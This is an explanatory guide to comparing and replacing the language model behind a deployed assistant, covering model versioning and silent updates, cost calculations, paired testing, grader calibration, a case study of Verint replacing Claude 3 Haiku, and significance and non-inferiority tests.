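# Replacing the language model behind a deployed assistant: comparing versions, weighing cost against quality, and handling silent changes

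## What can change in the model behind an assistant?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. An assistant is a product built around a model, such as a chat window that explains tax rules to the public or a tool that answers nurses' questions about their hospital's procedures. The organisation that builds and runs the assistant is the deployer. It usually rents access to the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on computers the provider controls. The deployer's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests from one program to another. Each request names a model and contains the text for it to work on, and the answer comes back through the same API.

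Renting a language model lets a small team offer something it could never have trained itself, but the team then depends on a provider that can improve, reprice or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists seven general-purpose models released in the GPT-6 line between 3 September and 17 November 2026. A deployer that chose one of them in September could reasonably ask by November whether another would do the work better, or do it as well for less. The model now in use is the incumbent, and a newer, smaller or cheaper model that might replace it is a candidate.

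### The layers of an assistant

The model is only one part of what users interact with. One example is GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service describes how it works in *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, and *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a post by its data scientists.

When a question arrives, ordinary code checks it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it contains any. The language model then sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question about guidance. If the question is about guidance, an embedding model converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compares this list with those for roughly 700,000 passages, which the team has cut from about 100,000 web pages, to find the closest matches.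 The language model receives these passages along with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer sends with every request. Here the instructions are to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and in GOV.UK style. One safety filter blocks unsuitable questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the finished answer before the user sees it.

The language model in this system sorts questions, writes answers and helps with checking. Replacing it changes all three functions at once, and a candidate that writes better answers could still sort questions worse. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, therefore recommends that deployers retest every prompt in the chain when the model changes. It also points out that search and writing fail separately. If the search returns the wrong page, the answer will be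 fluent but wrong, and a new model won't fix the search.

More layers are on the provider's side of the API. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Serving software runs them at some numerical precision and turns the result into text. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking what a host serves, therefore describes the served model by five items: the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the settings for generating and serving text, and the API's conventions, such as the format for calling outside tools. Answers alone can show that a service does not match its description, but not which of the five items differs.

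| Layer | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Provider |
| Serving software | Runs the weights and produces the text | Provider |
| Routing | Sends a request to one model or another | Provider, deployer or both |
| Safety filters | Block or check questions and answers | Provider, deployer or both |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Deployer, though a provider may add its own |
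| Retrieved documents | Supply the facts for an answer | Deployer |

Problems in the software and settings around a model can look like a worse model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its work had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model's weights. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug discarded earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words, which coincided with a 3% drop on one evaluation. Customers who called the same models directly through the API were not affected.

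Changing the weights can nonetheless affect behaviour more than changing the instructions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how older and newer versions of the same models rated the same research papers under varying prompts. When the prompt gave 30% as the acceptance rate, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changes to the prompt and client software moved any one model's acceptance share by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions ranged from 43 to 79 points. The experiment used only 24 papers. Peer review is also a matter of judgement, so answers that can be checked may well shift less. Still, a deployer should not count on a prompt to make a new model behave like the old one.

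### Tokens, prices and reasoning effort

Providers measure text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and charge by the million. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. Suppose a question, the system prompt and the retrieved passages come to 3,000 tokens, and the answer runs to 400. Then

- input: 3,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.006
- output: 400 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.004

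and the query costs one cent. The smaller GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, would cost a twentieth of that for the same number of tokens.

The number of tokens can change, however. Many current models generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", and bills the hidden tokens as output although the customer never sees them. An explanation on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens followed by a 300-token answer, which is billed as about 3,300 output tokens. At GPT-6 Sol's price, that output costs 3.3 cents, including 0.3 cents for the visible answer.

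The available effort levels and the default also differ between models. GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to medium effort, while GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets the effort to "none". A deployer who changes only the model name in a request may therefore get a different amount of reasoning, a different bill or an error message. In a comparison, each candidate is a model at a stated effort level.

### What a model's name fixes

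A snapshot is a model version that the provider promises not to change. It has its own fixed identifier, which often includes a date. An alias is a name that the provider may later point to a newer snapshot. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model's name does not reliably show whether the model behind it can change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped the date from names with its 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though it looks like an alias. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of how openly providers disclose changes, gives this name as an example of an alias in one passage and treats such names as fixed in another. Google recommends "stable" names such as gemini-3.5-flash for most live products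 and says these models "usually don't change", but it replaces the model behind gemini-flash-latest at every release. OpenAI's chat-latest follows whatever model ChatGPT is using. The company updated it in August, October and November 2026, each time recommending other models for live products.

Even a true snapshot doesn't fix the whole service. Anthropic holds the weights constant, but it warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had weakened both models on visual tasks. The fix improved the service but made earlier scores on those tasks out of date, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

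### Who makes the change

Sometimes the deployer chooses to replace the model. GOV.UK Chat began on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. A deployer considering a replacement can keep the current model running while it tests the new one, and can decide not to switch.

Deployers lose that last option when the provider retires the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail. The official record lists GOV.UK Chat's model as the Claude Sonnet 4 snapshot of 14 May 2025. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation company Make to its customers, gave that date for the model's removal from Anthropic's own API and listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement. GOV.UK Chat reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock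 service, which Anthropic's retirement dates do not cover, so the snapshot can still be available there after its removal from Anthropic's API. Once the provider gives notice, the deployer has until the retirement date to compare possible replacements with its current model.

The provider can also change what an existing name serves. It can do this openly, by moving an alias, or through a silent update, which is a change that affects a served model's behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Abraham and Bucknall include undisclosed changes to a safety classifier or routing policy, even if the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports likely undisclosed changes at several hosts, though none at OpenAI. After a silent update, the earlier version may be gone before the deployer knows there is anything to compare, and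 the deployer has no baseline unless it kept the earlier answers.

### Drift, chance and changing questions

An assistant's share of correct answers can fall from one month to the next while its model's name stays the same. The cause may be version drift, which is a change over time in the behaviour a deployer gets under one model name, beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. But the share can also fall when the model hasn't changed.

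Chance is one reason the same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. The model produces a set of probabilities for each next token, and the serving software commonly draws from them at random. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a less obvious cause. Computers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which affects the rounding and sometimes the text.

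Users' questions may have changed as well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists shifting inputs and randomness as sources of unforeseen outputs. An assistant that answers questions about medicines might well face harder ones in the weeks after a new drug comes on the market, and its results could worsen even if the model stayed the same.

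With a fixed set of test queries, changes in what users ask cannot affect the score. Running the set several times within a short period shows how much the score varies by chance. If a later score falls well outside that range, and the deployer has not changed its own prompt, documents or filters, drift is the likely explanation.

Live traffic is much harder to interpret. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code reached different users at different times. The company had difficulty distinguishing the first complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal evaluations did not initially reproduce the fault. Tools for identifying a served model may not help either, because most of them address substitution, where a host serves model B under the name of model A, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). Methods for telling A from B can average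 over many answers to remove the variation within each model, and this averaging may also hide a small drift in a model whose name stays the same.

### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. An organisation runs an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a month about medicines. The organisation has 500 test queries with agreed answers. The assistant currently uses model A, which costs one cent a query, as in the calculation above. The two possible replacements are B, a newer model, and C, a smaller one.

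| Model | Correct out of 500 | Share correct | Cost per query | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (incumbent) | 430 | 86% | $0.010 | $1,000 |
| B (newer) | 440 | 88% | $0.014 | $1,400 |
| C (smaller) | 420 | 84% | $0.002 | $200 |

The assistant could stay on model A or move to B or C. Moving to B would add $400 to the monthly bill and gain ten correct answers on the test. Moving to C would cut the bill by $800 and lose ten. If the test queries resemble the real ones, ten in 500 corresponds to 2,000 answers a month, and a wrong answer about a medicine may mean a wrong dose.

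## How is a candidate tested on the same queries as the incumbent?

The medicines example started with 500 good test queries and reliable marking, but producing these takes most of the work in a real comparison. The basic design is a paired comparison, in which the incumbent and the candidate answer the same queries and the deployer scores them query by query. This prevents either model from coming out ahead because it got easier questions.

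### Drawing and freezing the queries

The queries should come from real use. Public test sets are large and include reference answers, but they rarely match the assistant's subject, and a candidate may have been trained on them. Tursio sells software that lets office staff search company databases in ordinary English. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company drew 110 test questions from hundreds of production workloads and sorted them into easy, moderate and hard. The company deliberately included previously failed questions in the harder levels. Such a set is good for finding faults, but its pass rate is a poor guide to how often users encounter them.

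The deployer then freezes the set, so that every later candidate gets the same test. If the assistant searches documents, the deployer should also freeze the retrieved passages. Otherwise an edited web page can look like a change in the model. The deployer still has to test the complete assistant, including live search, before release. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends rerunning a frozen suite whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the document collection changes. Zhou built the framework from the literature and from work on one assistant in a clinical research product, and has not tested it across organisations.

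A random sample will contain few of the questions that matter most. Suppose 1% of the questions to the medicines assistant concern overdoses. A sample of 500 would include about five of them, far too few to show whether a candidate handles them safely. The deployer can collect 100 overdose questions separately and treat them as a stratum, a group with its own score. Pooling them with the rest would distort the average. If model A gets 86% of the 500 routine questions and 70% of the overdose questions right, the pooled score is 83.3%, but users would get right answers about 85.8% of the time because only 1% of their questions concern overdoses. Zhou also recommends a separate suite of questions that the assistant ought to refuse, such as a request for a diagnosis when the tool only explains software.

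### Running both models

Before anyone sees a result, the deployer should write down what the candidate must achieve. The rules might set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy on routine questions, a stricter limit for the high-stakes stratum, a maximum response time and a maximum cost. Zhou recommends tying each threshold to an action, such as blocking the release or asking for further review. Without written rules, people can easily relax a limit for a candidate they already like.

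Both models should run in the same period, with the order of requests shuffled. The incumbent's scores from last year shouldn't be reused, because the service may have changed under the same name. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends keeping the current reasoning effort where the new model supports it, and OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6 was to try one level lower as well. Deployers used to reduce random variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token. The GPT-6 models do not accept a temperature setting when reasoning is on, so repeated runs are more important. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites earlier measurements on open-weight models in which a single run per query missed 42% of the items on which behaviour had reliably changed.

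The deployer should log every response with the model identifier that the API returned, the time and all the settings. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (Wiese, 2026) proposes those items, plus a statement of any known drift, as a minimum for published evaluations. A deployer will also want the token counts and response times. If the log includes the full text of the answers, the deployer can mark them again should the marking scheme turn out to be faulty, even after the provider has withdrawn the model that wrote them.

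The people marking the answers should not know which model wrote them. Wiese's three raters worked blind and first practised on 20 shared answers. Their agreement then averaged 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If it fell below 0.67 in any week, they were to meet and settle the disputed answers.

A candidate that passes can then run in the background on live queries, with its answers recorded but hidden from users. Zhou recommends these shadow runs for high-risk uses because they include questions that nobody thought to put in the test set.

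### Correcting an automatic grader

Ten models answering 300 queries produce 3,000 answers, more than a small team can mark, so deployers often use another language model, the grader, to mark them. The grader fails some right answers and passes some wrong ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of right answers it passes, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it passes. Calibration estimates both rates by having people mark a sample of the same answers and comparing their verdicts with the grader's.

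Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. In the medicines example, model A got 430 of 500 queries right. The grader would pass 387 of those and 21 of the 70 wrong answers. That makes 408 passes, or a measured accuracy of 81.6%. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests recovers the true figure:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

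= (0.816 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.86

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction because uncorrected scores overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. Uncorrected scores also narrow the gap between two models. Model B's 440 right answers would give it an uncorrected score of 82.8%, so its two-point lead over A would appear to be 1.2 points.

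The correction's accuracy is limited by the calibration sample. For a grader with these error rates that passes 30% of a model's answers, Lee and colleagues found that estimating the true accuracy to within a range of less than ten points takes about 200 human-marked examples, even with unlimited test queries. They suggest a pilot of ten right and ten wrong answers to find out which kind needs more marking. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic judging in a live assistant, points out that no formula can recover the true number of defects when a grader with poor recall reports none.

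The formula works across models only if the grader's error rates are the same for each. Suppose model C, with 420 right answers, writes so fluently that the grader passes half of its wrong answers instead of 30%. C would then score 83.6% and appear to beat A. Correcting C's score with the error rates measured on A would raise it to 89.3%, further from the true 84%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a public exam-style test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One grader's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from people's marks for each model separately and uses the grader only to refine them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or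 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises measuring the grader's error rates on each model and claiming less where they differ.

A grader can have this fault even when its overall accuracy is high. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines a grader that scored 0.916 on F1, a common summary of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The grader's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on which prompt had produced the answer. On 300 matched cases, its labels showed a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts, while a second rater's labels showed only 2.3. The second rater was another language model, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily the true difference either. Crayton recommends checking the grader's labels on matched cases from both sides of the comparison, which applies to comparing models as well as prompts.

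### Replacing Claude 3 Haiku at Verint

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of how their employer, Verint, replaced the model behind its question-answering assistant. The assistant handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mainly for call-centre staff. It receives a question and a ranked set of passages, and a prompt tells the model to answer only from those passages, cite them and return the answer in XML, a tagged format that software can read. One tag means "I don't know". Verint had to replace the incumbent, Claude 3 Haiku, because it was approaching retirement.

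The team selected a replacement in six steps:

1. Take only models that have passed internal vetting and fit the cost limits.
2. Drop any that struggle to produce the required output format.
3. On each test set, count the "I don't know" answers and compare correctness with the incumbent's.
4. Drop any model with significantly more "I don't know" answers, significantly slower responses or measurably lower correctness on any set.
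5. Check the style of the rest, and if a prompt needs repair, test again afterwards.
6. From the models that remain, choose a combination that covers every region and type of input, using price and quality to decide between them.

Step 3 counts "I don't know" replies separately because Verint preferred them to confident wrong answers, but would not accept many of them when the passages could answer the question. Most automatic graders treat these replies as plain errors, so a single accuracy figure may not distinguish a model that guesses from one that declines.

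Eleven models passed the vetting. The test queries were 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public set whose questions require facts from more than one text; 200 from SQuAD, another public set; and some of Verint's own customer-service questions. The paper gives the number of Verint questions as 51, but its percentages fit 94. One reported rate is 1.06%, which matches one question in 94, whereas one in 51 would be about 1.96%.

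Three assessors marked 146 answers by hand (66 from HotpotQA, 55 from the internal set and 25 from SQuAD) without seeing the automatic verdicts. They had to make up rules as they went. One question asked how long a bank should take to respond to a report of a problem with a cash withdrawal. The answer gave the ten days for a provisional refund but left out the 45 days allowed for an investigation. One assessor passed it and two called it incomplete. The team settled on "correct" because the question had not directly asked for the extra detail. In another case, an assessor misread the passage and passed a wrong answer about state benefits.

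The team dropped SQuAD at this point because it had produced too few wrong answers to calibrate a grader. On the other two sets, they compared five graders with the human marks. Three of the graders came from RAGAS, a public toolkit, and the team wrote the other two.

| Grader | Internal: right answers passed | Internal: wrong answers passed | HotpotQA: right answers passed | HotpotQA: wrong answers passed |
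|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS correctness | 76% | 69% | 75% | 20% |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 88% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| RAGAS relevance | 81% | 81% | 67% | 40% |
| Own, checks against reference answer | 86% | 50% | 85% | 30% |
| Own, checks against source passages | 91% | 38% | 88% | 10% |

The last grader was clearly the best, and the team used it for the comparison. Its false-positive rates are still very uncertain because its human-marked sample contained only 14 wrong answers from the internal set and eight from HotpotQA. The 90% interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability according to the method, is 19% to 58% on the internal set and 1% to 28% on HotpotQA.

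To compare two models, the software repeatedly drew plausible error rates from those ranges. In each round it turned every pass or fail into a probability that the answer was right, then averaged the difference between the models. The results below are in percentage points relative to Claude 3 Haiku. "IDK" is the percentage of "I don't know" answers.

| Model | Internal: IDK | Internal: difference (90% interval) | HotpotQA: IDK | HotpotQA: difference (90% interval) |
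|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (incumbent) | 11.7 | – | 5.5 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | 7.5 | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 4.3 | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | 8.0 | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) |
| Nova Micro | 11.7 | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | 4.0 | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) |
| Nova Lite | 4.3 | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | 10.5 | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2.1 | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | 4.0 | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) |
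| Nova Pro | 5.3 | +5.6 (0.7 to 11.2) | 4.0 | +6.8 (2.5 to 11.4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.3 | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | 2.5 | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 4.3 | +5.6 (0.2 to 11.6) | 2.0 | +5.5 (2.0 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 3.2 | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | 3.5 | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.1 | +9.1 (4.2 to 14.7) | 4.5 | +5.6 (1.7 to 9.7) |

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and 120B are missing because they could not reliably produce the XML. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added examples of the format to its prompt. In step 4, the team removed Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B on correctness and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on speed. It next removed Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, because 7.5% of its answers on the internal set had style faults, compared with 2.1% with reasoning off.

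Gemma's removal seems to conflict with the written rule. Step 4 excludes models that are measurably worse than the incumbent, but Gemma was slightly better on both sets and answered "I don't know" less often. The team dropped it because its intervals included negative values, so they could not be confident that it improved on the incumbent. Requiring a confident improvement is stricter than requiring no measurable loss, and the paper acknowledges that small samples may have eliminated some models unnecessarily.

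Of the five remaining candidates, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the largest gains, but it was in the highest price tier and unavailable in three of the four non-US regions that the paper lists. Verint chose Qwen3-32B with reasoning off as its main model. It was in the lowest price tier, available in all four regions, and took about 0.6 seconds to respond, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the incumbent. Qwen3-32B cannot process files, so Verint moved that work to Nova 2 Lite.

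I would trust the order of the models in this study more than the size of the gaps.

 

The method assumes before grading that every answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, which pulls all its estimates towards 50%. The grader passed 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers on the internal set, but the method estimates the model's true accuracy at 60.8%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with the same average error rates, gives about 84%. The method also shrinks the differences between models. Qwen3-32B led Nova 2 Lite by 8.4 points in the grader's verdicts and by 4.9 points in the method's estimates, while the formula would put the lead at about 16 points.

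Both calculations assume that the grader is equally accurate on every model. Casey and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that their grader can consult reference material, so it is less likely to repeat a model's mistakes. Fiedler's biology result shows how much the calculations depend on this assumption. 22 wrong answers spread over so many models are too few to test it. The grader ran on Claude Sonnet 4, from the same provider as the incumbent and two of the candidates. The tests were entirely in English, although the assistant serves customers in several languages.

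### Calibrating a grader that compares answers

Graders who compare two answers side by side can favour one because of where it appears. Wiese's study, which followed three unnamed models for ten weeks on 240 fixed prompts, corrected for this every week. People scored the answers to 30 anchor prompts from this set, while GPT-4 Turbo compared answers in random order. Wiese then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores, with an extra term for the advantage of position.

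The correction subtracts that term from the log-odds of each choice. Suppose a grader picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and their natural logarithm is about 0.41. If the position advantage measured on the anchors is also 0.41, subtracting it leaves zero, which means even odds.

Before correction, the grader's weekly agreement with people ranged from 0.38 to 0.52 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. After correction, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.68. A small, regular amount of human marking therefore improved the grader considerably, but much disagreement remained, and correcting for position bias does not remove a grader's preference for one model's style. The study deserves some caution because it has a single author and some of its references do not match the text. For example, the reference for keeping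 a model's knowledge current leads to a paper on predicting depression.

### Changing the name or rewriting the prompt

The incumbent has an advantage in most comparisons because the deployer has spent months or years fitting the prompt to it. Testing the candidate with the same prompt shows what users would get if the deployer switched today. Rewriting the prompt for each candidate shows how well the assistant could work on that model after some effort, and a candidate that fails with the original prompt can pass with a rewritten one.

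A deployer who rewrites the prompt for the candidate should tune it on different queries from those used to compare the models, and should give the incumbent's prompt a comparable round of improvement. Otherwise, gains from better instructions will look like gains from the new model.

OpenAI's advice has varied with the model. *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends changing the model name first and leaving short, explicit prompts alone. *Using GPT-5.5* calls that model "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement" and recommends starting again from the smallest prompt that does the job. *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* recommends running the existing prompts first to set a baseline. Running them first is sensible for any candidate because it shows whether anything needs fixing.

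At Verint, the existing prompt needed little change. Casey and colleagues tested five rewritten prompts on Nova 2 Lite and compared each with the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. Putting the key instructions in capitals gained 2.6 points on the internal set and 1.7 on HotpotQA, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance. A second manual version, which also asked for supporting evidence, made almost no difference on HotpotQA. The version produced by Amazon's prompt optimiser scored 2.5 points higher on the internal set and 3.3 points lower on HotpotQA.

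The other two prompts came from MIPROv2, a program that writes and tests prompts automatically. They gained 8.0 and 6.6 points on the internal set but scored slightly lower on HotpotQA. They also raised the share of "I don't know" answers on the internal set from 2.1% to 7.5% and 6.4%, probably because the team had paired half of the training questions with the wrong passages and made "I don't know" the right answer to them, which favored more cautious prompts. Overall, the old prompt carried over well.

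Tursio's prompts, written for GPT-4-32k in 2023, passed every regression test on that model. Tripathi and colleagues report that the same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names and missed unstated instructions that the old model had inferred, such as sorting by date when a user asked about the "last three months". GPT-4.5-preview also sometimes returned output that the software could not read. After the team rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

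Neither perfect score means that the assistant makes no mistakes, because each model's prompts had been adjusted until they passed the tests on that model. Fresh questions would test both versions more fairly.

The design of the two assistants may explain much of the difference. Verint's model writes an answer for a person, who can tolerate an odd phrase. Tursio's assistant makes an average of 33 model calls per query and turns the results into database operations. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal error, about 3% of queries would fail. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also suggests that elaborate prompts transfer less well to a new model. The study changed only the model's name in systems that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. In nearly every model family, the more complex of two prompts led to many more cases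 where the newer model misjudged a document that the older one had judged correctly.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. With the 110-question test set and a fixed routine of testing, rewriting failed prompts and retesting, the company cut that to a couple of weeks. Meanwhile, some prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and the deployer pays for the extra input tokens on every call.

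## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

In the medicines example, model B got ten more of the 500 test queries right than model A, and model C got ten fewer. Another 500 queries from the same users would produce slightly different totals even if the models stayed the same. Before acting on a gap of ten, the deployer needs to know how much of it could be due to chance.

### Counting disagreements

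To settle this, the deployer has to count how often each model was right when the other was wrong, because the totals alone don't show it.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 405 | 25 | 430 |
| A wrong | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

Give each query a score of +1 if only B got it right, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is B's lead, and the spread of the scores shows how far that average could move by chance:

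- lead: (35 − 25) / 500 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points
- variance: (35 + 25) / 500 − 0.02² = 0.1196
- standard error: √(0.1196 / 500) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 points

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of B's lead, from −1.0 to +5.0 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference about 95% of the time. So B could plausibly be anywhere from one point worse than A to five points better.

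This calculation is old, but people rarely used it to compare language models before *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explained how. It treats the test queries as a random sample of the questions users might ask. If the deployer chose the queries because they were hard, the interval does not apply to ordinary traffic.

A deployer who ignored the pairing would calculate a standard error for each model (1.55 points for A and 1.45 for B) and combine them as √(1.55² + 1.45²), which is 2.13. The interval would then be −2.2 to +6.2. Pairing narrows it because the two models tend to do badly on the same questions, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared variation. Without pairing, the deployer would need about 945 queries for each model to get the same precision.

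For the same reason, overlapping error bars on a chart do not show that two models are indistinguishable. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the separate intervals for Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-27B overlap, but Grok's failure rate on the same scenarios was 19.1 points higher than Qwen's, with a paired interval of 5.2 to 32.9.

### McNemar's test

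McNemar's test uses only the 60 queries on which A and B disagreed. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any disagreement, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 35 would occur about 25% of the time (p = 0.245). By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if p is below 5%, so B's lead is not significant. To reach significance on 60 disagreements, B would have to win at least 39 to 21, a lead of 3.6 points.

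That threshold depends on how often the models disagree. If A and B had disagreed on only 20 queries and B had won 15 of them, its lead would still be 2 points, but p would be 0.041. A small gap between two very similar models can therefore be better evidence than the same gap between two very different ones.

The figures above come from the exact version of the test, which is cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that its false-alarm rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, although its nominal rate is 5%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their 9,595 test scenarios. For A and B it gives p = 0.20, which doesn't change the conclusion, but it can matter in close cases. In one medical study they reanalysed,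 the disagreements split 16 to 6, and p was 0.053 by the exact test and 0.035 by mid-p.

### "No significant difference" and "as good"

C costs a fifth as much per query as A. Nobody expects it to perform better than A, but the deployer wants to know whether it is good enough.

| | C right | C wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| A wrong | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

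C scored 2 points lower than A, with a standard error of 1.4 and a 95% interval of −4.8 to +0.8 for the difference. The loss is not significant (exact McNemar test, p = 0.20), but that doesn't show that C performs as well as A. Switching to C would save $800 a month, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 4.8 points, which would mean 4,800 more wrong answers a month.

A significance test assumes that there is no difference unless the data provide strong evidence of one. A small test seldom provides such evidence, so a deployer who wants a result of "no significant difference" can get one by running fewer queries.

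Some published comparisons treat a difference that is not statistically significant as no difference. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* describes a cheap configuration with 76.0% accuracy as equivalent to one with 77.4%, because the gap is within the confidence intervals. Its table of equivalents also pairs the 77.4% configuration with one that scored 70.1%. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* groups four chatbots into a "statistically comparable performance tier" because most pairs did not differ significantly. The tier includes ChatGPT-5.2 (93.5%) and Grok 4.20 (91.5%), which did differ significantly from each other. DeepSeek-R1 (92.1%) did not differ significantly from either. If "not significantly different" meant "equal", ChatGPT and Grok would both equal DeepSeek but not each other.

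### Testing for non-inferiority

Drug trials often compare a new treatment with an established one, and regulators have developed a better test for that purpose. The researcher first fixes a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, apply the same test to a candidate model and a reference model that process the same data. If d is the candidate's true accuracy minus the incumbent's, and Δ is the margin, the two hypotheses are:

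- H₀: d ≤ −Δ (the candidate is worse by at least the margin)
- H₁: d > −Δ (the candidate is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin)

The test now assumes that the candidate is unacceptable unless the data show otherwise. The candidate passes if the whole 95% interval is above −Δ. Guidance from two drug regulators uses an equivalent rule: the US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) and the European Union EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). A candidate whose true loss equals the margin then has a 2.5% chance of passing.

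With a margin of 3 points, C fails because its interval extends down to −4.8, and B passes because its interval goes no lower than −1.0. The deployer can't claim that B is better than A, but can replace A with B with little risk of a serious loss in overall accuracy.

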